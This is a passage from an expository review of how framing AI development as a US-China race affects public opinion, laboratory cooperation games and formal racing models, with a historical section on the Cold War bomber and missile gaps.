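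*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users either of the two countries' competition in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was strongest among men and university graduates, and the researchers think nationalism probably explains it. The result is relevant to the race frame because thinking about the rivalry made people more willing to give something up, in this case privacy. But the reminder of sanctions also brought up a real grievance. The experiment also compared people who had been reminded of the rivalry with people who may not have been thinking about it, so it did not test the effect of describing the same rivalry in different ways.

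*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. They gave higher estimates than the control group of the chance that the two countries would cooperate on AI within the next 100 years. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections at 28 percent, compared with 23 percent in the control group. With about 21 people in each group, the pilot could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or larger, about eight times the average in the research on political metaphors. The estimates also may not reflect support for cooperation, since someone may think it more likely without wanting it more. The pilot is best treated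 as a starting point for a larger study.

### What the polls asked

Without a proper experiment, most of the evidence about American opinion comes from polls, and their results, including the share of Americans who consider leadership in AI important, depend heavily on the wording. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest". Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. The results were almost the same when they were asked how concerned they would be if China led, with 72 percent again choosing 6 or higher.

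Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that respondents placed less importance on American leadership than RAND's had. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, using verbal answer choices instead of a numerical scale. American leadership was "extremely" or "very" important to 43 percent, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too or not at all important to 22 percent. The difference from RAND's 72 percent need not mean that opinion changed in a year, since a 6 out of 10 may correspond to "somewhat".

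RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because respondents rated AI leadership without comparing it with any other goal, and a person can give a 10 to any number of goals.

In other polls, respondents chose between safety and speed. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty percent of respondents, and 79 percent of Republicans, chose to keep the rules, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question did not give China as a reason to hurry. A Fox News poll in December 2025 did, and Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters still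 favoured a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

The polling firm Change Research asked about the trade-off most bluntly. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters a milder version of the question, in which stricter rules would make American companies less competitive globally, and most also preferred the rules. Pessimism about AI helps explain these results. In the firm's February 2026 survey, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to change their lives within five years, and of those,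 43 percent expected the change to be for the worse and 25 percent for the better.

Advocacy groups have paid for some of the polling. In June 2024 a nonprofit that campaigns for caution in AI development polled 1,040 Americans, and TIME published the results. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who cared only about beating China could also have chosen it. America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, concluded from an undated survey that the threat of China leading in AI can weaken support for limits on the technology. Even in that survey, only a minority wanted rapid development.

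Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a December 2025 experiment whose method makes it harder for a slogan to determine people's answers. The experiment included 14,239 people in seven countries, 2,012 of them Americans. Each person saw pairs of imaginary regulations and picked one from each pair. The regulations varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features all varied at once, the researchers could calculate how much each contributed to the choice.

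People chose a regulation aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44 percent. This 12-point gap is much narrower than in most of the polls, partly because in many pairs both regulations had the same aim. When the aims differed, the split was probably nearer 60 to 40. Among the countries surveyed, the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too weak to be statistically significant. Overall, people preferred safety about as strongly for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace, although the case for keeping up with a rival is easiest to make about weapons. None of the options mentioned a race or a rival, however, so the experiment doesn't show how people would weigh safety against falling behind.

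The polls that put caution against speed or innovation compare as follows, in percent:

| Source and date | What speed or innovation would bring | Caution | Speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | A decisive advantage over China | 50 | 23 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Faster development of AI | 80 | 9 |
| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 |
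| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025, seven countries | Stronger technological innovation | 56 | 44 |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Less risk of losing the lead to China | a majority | a minority |

The share for speed doubled between the Gallup and Fox polls, but mentioning China may not be the reason. Eleven percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure, whereas the two answers in the Fox poll account for nearly everyone. The polls also reached different kinds of people and described caution differently. Only randomly assigning respondents to two wordings within one survey could separate the effect of mentioning China from these other differences.

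Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2024 poll, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), includes two questions about banning local data centres, with the ban worded identically in both. When the only alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI, 57 percent chose the ban, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules. This 19-point difference is larger than almost any effect of a metaphor in the crime experiments. It suggests that a race frame could have more effect by removing a middle option from the debate than by making people dislike that option.

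### Wanting to lead and wanting rules

Americans who want their country to lead in AI are largely the same people who want safety rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78 percent of respondents in the RAND survey rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Because 72 percent rated American leadership that highly, at least half of the sample must have rated both goals at 6 or higher.

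These answers don't contradict each other, because neither question mentioned a trade-off. People can also want a lead without wanting to go faster. In the March 2025 poll that Swartz describes, most voters supported slowing down China's AI development as well as maintaining America's lead. A voter can want both strict rules at home and tight export controls without contradiction. Fear of foreign attacks can be a reason to support both. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 percent of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States.

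People may also doubt that the trade-off is real. Someone who thinks safety rules would barely slow American companies can support them "even if it means falling behind" without expecting to fall behind. The poll questions also don't specify the length of the delay, so "more slowly" might mean a week or ten years. A voter who accepts an unspecified delay in a survey might reject a specific one after a campaign full of advertisements about China. The majorities for caution are therefore good evidence of which way Americans lean, but weaker evidence of how much of a lead they would give up.

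These surveys are poor evidence on whether the race frame persuades people. Most Americans favour safety rules despite years of hearing that AI is a race, so the frame has clearly not persuaded them to abandon caution. But support for rules might have been higher if they had never heard the frame.

Worry about China may have more effect on whom people trust to manage AI than on whether they want oversight. Respondents in the RAND survey also chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as having no opinion, though it could equally mean that respondents distrusted everyone on the list. Among those who chose an institution or said no oversight was necessary, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who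 were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the American government or private companies, but they were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

Americans are more divided about international rules than about safety. The political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of the seven countries preferred international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers may want to protect their countries' position, but did not test whether talk of a race contributes to this.

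### Who Americans think is ahead

Claims that China is ahead in AI match what many Americans already believe. In June 2026, 36 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent said the United States was. Eighteen percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. People who use chatbots were somewhat more likely than others to say the United States was ahead (16 percent compared with 9 percent), but the two groups were equally likely to say China was.

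This belief is not entirely new. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked about half of their respondents to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. 46 percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent rated Chinese research that highly. One study they cite estimated China's AI capability at the time to be about half of America's. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because only Pew asked people to compare the countries directly. Voters and politicians can act on the belief whether or not China actually leads.

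In Pew's results, the groups more likely to think China was ahead in AI were less likely to think American leadership was important. Democrats, including people who lean towards the party, were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43 against 30 percent), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 against 54 percent). Women were also more likely than men to put China ahead and less likely to think leadership very important. Believing China is ahead could still affect how much individuals care about leading, since Republicans might care even more if they thought China was winning. But the differences between groups suggest that party loyalty and general attitudes to national power influence the desire to lead more than beliefs about who is ahead.

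In questions about trade-offs, "ceding the lead" may also sound like a small loss to people who think China is already ahead, because they don't believe America has a lead to give up. Pollsters could check this by comparing their answers with those of people who think America is ahead.

### The missing experiment

A proper test of the race frame would give everyone the same facts about American and Chinese AI, such as spending, the performance of leading models and recent safety incidents. One group would read a version that calls AI development a race, and another would read that both countries are developing AI. The second group's introduction and policy questions could not mention a race. Because the metaphor is already familiar, a third version could say outright that AI development is not a race.

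The researchers would also need to vary what people believe about who is ahead. Within each group, some people would read evidence that China leads on a particular measure, some would read evidence that the United States does, and the rest would read neither. This would separate the effect of the word "race" from the effect of believing that one's country is behind. Testing whether the word has more influence on people who think China is ahead would take about 12,000 people, four times as many as simply comparing the race version with the plain one.

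Participants should first write down what they think the government should do, before they see any list of policies. Coders could then count how often participants mention safety testing or an agreement with China. Only open-ended answers like these show which options people think of unprompted, and they are also where the metaphors in the crime experiments had their largest effects. Participants would then choose between policies with specific drawbacks, such as a safety test that delays new models by three months or by a year. Varying the delay would show how long a delay people would accept for safety, and whether the word "race" makes them accept less.

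Recruiting officials would be the hardest part, because congressional staff and civil servants who work on AI are few and busy. But the public's answers may be a poor guide to theirs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others. With 400 officials in two groups, a single question could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so each official would have to judge several cases. If officials who read about a race proposed talks with China less often than the other group, but supported talks just as much when they saw them on a list, the race framing would have narrowed the options they thought of without changing their preferences.

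## Laboratory games about rivalry, naming and falling behind

People in a laboratory game, unlike survey respondents, earn money that depends on both their own and another player's choices. Researchers can keep the payoffs fixed and change only the game's name to see whether people respond to the name or the payoffs.

### Two games a developer might be playing

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Cooperating is the best choice for a hunter who expects the other to cooperate too, but one who doesn't will settle for a hare.

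Two AI developers who share the risk of an accident could be in either game. Suppose winning is worth 10 points and losing is worth nothing. If both developers are careful, there is no accident and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 points on average. If only one hurries, that developer wins unless there is an accident. If both hurry, their chances are even again. Whenever either developer hurries, an accident may destroy the prize and make both lose 20 points.

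If that chance is 10 percent, hurrying alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. The full set of average payoffs, with A's first, is a prisoner's dilemma:

| 10 percent chance of disaster | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −2, 7 |
| A hurries | 7, −2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A gets 7 instead of 5 by hurrying if B is careful, and 2.5 instead of −2 if B also hurries. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and get 2.5 each, although they would each get 5 if both were careful.

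Doubling the chance of disaster turns the game into a stag hunt:

| 20 percent chance of disaster | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful, but should still hurry if B hurries. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to this one when the chance of disaster reaches one in six. A bigger prize can turn it back into a prisoner's dilemma. If winning were worth 20 points, a developer would get 12 points by hurrying alone and 10 if both were careful, even with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

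Trust matters only in the stag hunt. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, A should be careful only if B is at least 80 percent likely to be careful. If the chance of disaster is 40 percent, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

### Formal models of racing and restraint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a similar choice between two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike in the example above, a state that pauses can still win. A racing state beats a pausing one about 82 percent of the time if the two are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty about the technology is low.

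Under those conditions, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Stable means that neither state gains by breaking the pause. If its rival races, a state does better by pausing only if the catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.

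The formulas also show that greater danger strengthens the case for an agreement but may weaken the case for pausing alone. Raising the risk from 15 to 30 percent lowers the requirement for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.6, which agrees with the example, but raises the requirement for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 21. The second requirement rises because, in the model, riskier development is also faster, so a state that pauses alone is less likely to win and its pause prevents fewer catastrophes. If racing becomes more dangerous without becoming faster, both requirements fall, to about 0.3 and 3.1.

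A capability gap affects the two states' incentives differently. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. This leading state gains nothing by breaking a mutual pause, however mild the catastrophe. The trailing state will keep to the pause only if the catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

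These numbers can't show which game the United States and China are in. In the model, each state makes a single decision with no chance to respond, and both know how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, but their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. None of it measures how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

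Rivals have more ways to sustain restraint when they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing", in which firms slow down to let safety catch up, are stable. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

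Faster safety research also favours pacing in this model but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk rises in proportion to the distance between AI and safety, mutual racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI can.

Both models therefore have a middle range in which the incentives allow two outcomes, and each side's expectations determine which one occurs. If the race frame affects the choices of self-interested rivals at all, it is most likely to do so in this range.

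### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The best-known test of how a game's name affects play is by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004). They had 48 American students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with the same partner. Some students heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", but the payoffs were identical.

The literature review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the Community name. Together, these figures imply that players in the Wall Street Game cooperated about a third of the time or less. Liberman, Samuels and Ross also collected predictions from people who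 knew the players, but a player's reputation for cooperation or self-interest did not predict what that player did.

This gap is about twice as large as the biggest ones in the beast and virus experiments, but it comes from 48 people in only 24 pairs, and partners who play seven rounds together influence each other. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) had 448 people play once and found 18.5 points more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game".

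Other attempts have had less success. The 2023 review gives figures for six experiments that compared a cooperative name with a competitive one. In four, people cooperated more under the cooperative name, by between 8.7 and 34.6 points, and in two they cooperated less, by 0.5 and 8.9 points. The average gap, weighted by number of participants, is about 12 points. That average is rough because some experiments counted cooperative choices and others measured how much money people gave to a common fund.

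The review also lists four experiments that compared a labelled game with an unlabelled one, and none found a significant difference. Steen and colleagues likewise found that neither of their crime metaphors differed detectably in effect from plain language. But an unlabelled game may not be neutral. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that people bring their own associations to a game described in abstract terms, and that these can affect their choices about as much as a label does. Some players may think of a market, for example, while others think of a team.

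The 2023 review's team also ran an experiment in Zurich with 188 people. The game was called "Community", "Wall Street", "Environment" or a neutral name. In groups of four, each player decided how many of 20 points to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. When people played once, the average contribution was between 10.5 and 11.9 points under every name, with no significant differences.

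A gap appeared when people played ten rounds with changing partners. Contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, although they had started at similar levels. The result is suggestive at best, because the reported p-value of 0.001 assumes the players were independent. There were only two sessions for each name, and the people in a session kept meeting each other, so a few selfish players early on could have lowered everyone else's contributions.

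### Whether names change wishes or expectations

A player who cooperates more in a "Community Game" may have become more generous, or may expect the other player to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations by having some pairs move one after the other, so that the second player knew the first player's choice and didn't have to guess it. If the word "Community" made people more generous, these second players should still have cooperated more under that name, but the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own choice. They concluded that the name helps people coordinate, because each player can use it to predict what the other is likely to do.

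Results from dictator games support the same conclusion. In these games, one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so neither has to guess what the other will do. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) found that describing choices as giving or taking changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but had no such effect in the dictator game. There is at least one exception. *Investigating Dishonesty* cites an experiment in which describing a dictator game in terms of taxes, to evoke American party loyalties, did affect how people divided the money. Wording that touches on political identity may therefore change what people want, and talk of a race with China could well be such wording.

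People can also form different expectations from the same name. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more when the game was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This fits the expectations account, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with players who moved in turn, because people may report expectations that justify a choice they have already made.

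Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, propose that names change how much conflict of interest people see in a situation. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since someone who sees a conflict may both want to beat the other player and expect to be attacked. On balance the evidence favours the explanation based on expectations, but it comes mostly from strangers playing for small sums, and it doesn't rule out some change in what people want.

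For states, it matters a great deal whether a name changes what people want or what they expect others to do. If it changed only what people wanted, American speeches about a race would affect AI policy by making Americans keener to win. If it changes expectations, the speeches could also affect decisions in Beijing, even if nobody there wants a race. In the example of the developers facing a 20 percent chance of disaster, A should be careful if it thinks B is 85 percent likely to be careful. If A hears B's leaders describe AI as a race and lowers that estimate to 75 percent, A should hurry, although the payoffs and A's goals have not changed. B can work this out and has a reason to hurry first, so the speeches might start a security dilemma.

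This can happen only if the risk of disaster is high enough. In the 10 percent table, A should hurry even if B is certain to be careful, so no speech or reassurance could make things worse or better. Laboratory players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma partly because many will cooperate with anyone who does the same, which in effect makes it a stag hunt for them. Governments may have less goodwill, but a large shared danger could give them the same incentives without it.

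A slogan should also matter less to someone who has better information. The students knew almost nothing about their partners except the name of the game, whereas governments have intelligence reports and decades of experience with each other. The players who moved second ignored the name because they could see what their partner had done. If states behave the same way, being able to check what a rival is doing would protect them from alarming language better than a promise to stop using it.

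### An experiment on an idealised AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a game designed to resemble AI development. 340 people completed it online in pairs, each playing a company in a "technological race" for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

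The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. People's choices in a separate task, where they picked one of six gambles, did not predict who would take risks in the race.

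The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had behaved in the other two, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounts for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the difference may not be a response to the lower risk.

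The payoffs help explain why people took so many risks even in the 90 percent group. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. But two players who both try to stay ahead can do very badly. If both choose Unsafe in all nine rounds, each can expect about 7 points, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

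After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their opponents. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. With that method, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Players who chose Unsafe first also chose it more often later, but this was significant only in the simplest analysis.

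The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant when the analysis includes first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it excludes them (p = 0.113). After an Unsafe choice, however, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because players who like taking risks get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

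The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to gamble, because choosing Unsafe could cause a setback only for players who won. In the developers' example, a disaster harms both sides, so whoever is behind has more reason to be careful. The experiment is therefore a better model of a company risking its own product than of a country risking a catastrophe for everyone.

Every pair played under the same competitive rules and read the same text about a race. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they have a rival, but not how they would have behaved without one or if the task had been described differently. Describing the same payoffs to half the pairs as a "technology partnership" would test the effect of the wording, and a separate comparison in which half the pairs played for a prize that didn't depend on finishing first would test the effect of rivalry.

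In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk and to their opponents, and rewording the task without changing its rules could change their choices. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so they may have been sensitive to wording partly because they failed to follow the game.

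## Bomber gap, missile gap and window of vulnerability, 1955–1983

Three times between 1955 and 1983, prominent Americans warned that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range nuclear weapons or soon would. They were wrong about the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap". The later "window of vulnerability" was based on a real Soviet build-up, but those who warned of it exaggerated the danger.

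These episodes are better evidence about gap claims than about the word "race", because the people who made the claims also gave figures for Soviet strength. It is impossible to know what Americans would have built if nobody had claimed a gap. But declassified estimates record what American intelligence agencies believed from year to year, so it is possible to check whether policy changed when those beliefs did.

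### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. They saw a formation of ten, then two of nine. The CIA's official history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* treats this as a deception in which the same ten or so aircraft flew past several times. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that nobody has confirmed the deception. Either way, Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many Bisons as it had shown.

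In 1954, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 it forecast 400 Bison jet heavy bombers by that date, plus 300 propeller-driven Bear heavy bombers. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in its bomber force. The analysts warned in 1956 that they could not be confident in their figures, partly because Soviet leaders might concentrate on missiles instead, which they did.

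According to Kaplan, the Air Force based its high bomber estimates on several assumptions. Its analysts estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory that made the Bison, assumed that two shifts of workers would become steadily faster, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviet Union to build. They also believed that Soviet leaders wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers.

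CIA economists used the tail numbers on Bison bombers to show that the Air Force had overestimated production. The tail numbers in photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making the bombers in batches of five, not ten, so output was about half what the Air Force thought. Air Force analysts replied that there were too few photographs to prove it.

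Aerial photography supported the economists. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes found no Bisons at nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, according to *Metz, France*, a museum's web page. President Eisenhower's White House could then refuse Air Force requests for additional B-52s, the main American heavy bomber. But the flights were secret, so Eisenhower could not show Congress why.

The alarm still led Congress to give the Air Force about $900 million more in 1956 than Eisenhower had requested. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) listed 555 American B-52s in mid-1961, compared with about 150 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers. But the demand for more bombers was older than the gap claim. In January 1948, seven years before the Moscow display, a presidential commission wanted 120 more bombers than President Truman did, according to Arms Control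 Wonk (2012). The gap claim therefore strengthened an existing campaign, and there is little sign that it pushed a more cautious policy off the agenda.

### Sputnik and the forecast of 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch changed American space policy as well as military planning.

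American intelligence agencies responded with very high forecasts. In November 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. A month later they moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, describes the second forecast as the greatest overestimate of the period. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBM, by 1961.

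Kaplan found no solid evidence behind the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles. He thinks that when the Soviet bombers failed to appear, the Air Force reused the number from its bomber forecast, along with the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough for a surprise attack. This explanation is plausible, but the analysts were also reacting to a Soviet missile test and satellite launch. Even the CIA staff who had just proved the Air Force wrong about bombers accepted the missile forecast.

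The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, added to the alarm in November 1957 with a secret report warning that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The committee proposed $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a whole year's defence budget, with about half for civilian fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the spending and refused to publish the report, but the Washington Post described its contents in December.

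The government then favoured some of the committee's ideas over others. After the Soviet launches, according to Bird and Bird, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes and gave students new financial help. It never built the national shelter system. The Air Force agreed to spread its bombers over more bases and keep some in the air, but it resisted putting them in underground shelters, which officers said would cost perhaps $10 billion. Kaplan suspects another motive. The Air Force could argue for buying more bombers if planners expected to lose many on the ground, and shelters would have weakened that argument.

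Bomber shelters are a clear example of an alternative that was rejected during the missile gap. Fear of falling behind does not explain the rejection, because the shelters were meant to protect against the very attack people feared. The Air Force's interests fit the rejection better.

### The missing missiles

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel who worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, thought this was far too few for the forecast to be right. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. Instead of concluding that the forecast was wrong, he told his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, that the CIA was missing or hiding tests.

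Symington, a Democrat who wanted to be president, took Lanphier to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Dulles had Lanphier's claim checked, and investigators found nothing to support it. They suspected that his Air Force sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier's company stood to gain from a large American missile programme, and Symington from a scandal about Eisenhower's defence policy. But both could have believed the claim, because someone who is sure that a rival is building quickly will see a lack of evidence as a failure of intelligence.

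The CIA also found it hard to interpret an absence of evidence. Two of its analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, wrote a secret history of the dispute in the early 1970s, which Bird and Bird also reprint. They recount that a panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place when it met in August. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The forecasts came down, but not by nearly enough, because analysts still assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the missile it was testing.

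Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American overestimates of Soviet missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied his statements that spring and accepted this one as fact. He wanted the political benefits of a large missile force without having to build it, and the Americans who claimed there was a missile gap helped him by repeating his boasts.

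The forecasts for mid-1961 fell as that date approached:

| Date of forecast | Main view of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Air Force view |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 (missiles, not launchers) | the same |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | |

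The military services' estimates matched their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate any new American ICBMs, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. The CIA preferred 400. The later count was 91 launchers. The Army and Navy were closest, but few people at the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously because their motive was obvious. Naval intelligence also had a reputation for underestimating the Soviet Union, and its chief had refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

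Service interests can't explain the whole error, though. The CIA didn't buy missiles, yet its forecast was more than four times too high. According to its 1968 review, analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them. Once the CIA had to produce a figure, Soviet secrecy and American inexperience would probably have led to an overestimate even without pressure from the Air Force. That pressure helps explain why the highest numbers lasted so long and reached so many people.

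By 1960 there was already some evidence against a large Soviet missile force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that building 500 operational missiles on the forecast schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, and nobody could find them. According to Kaplan, the intelligence staff of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, explained this away by showing visitors photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries where, they said, the Soviet Union was hiding its missiles.

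### Eisenhower's resistance and Kennedy's campaign

When critics began to talk about a missile gap in 1958, Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the predicted bomber gap had not appeared. Goodpaster reported that analysts had counted on a second Bison bomber factory that never existed and had made other false assumptions about production. Eisenhower felt justified in resisting a new build-up on the scale his critics wanted.

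Eisenhower could not explain his confidence in public because the U-2 was secret. Symington and most other Senate Democrats heard mainly the Air Force's estimates, as did the strategists at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. To be cautious, the strategists tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they did not know that some agencies expected just 50. In their best-known paper, Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that the number of missiles mattered less than whether American forces could survive a first strike. Whether they could survive was a better question, but his pessimistic answer relied on the same inflated estimates.

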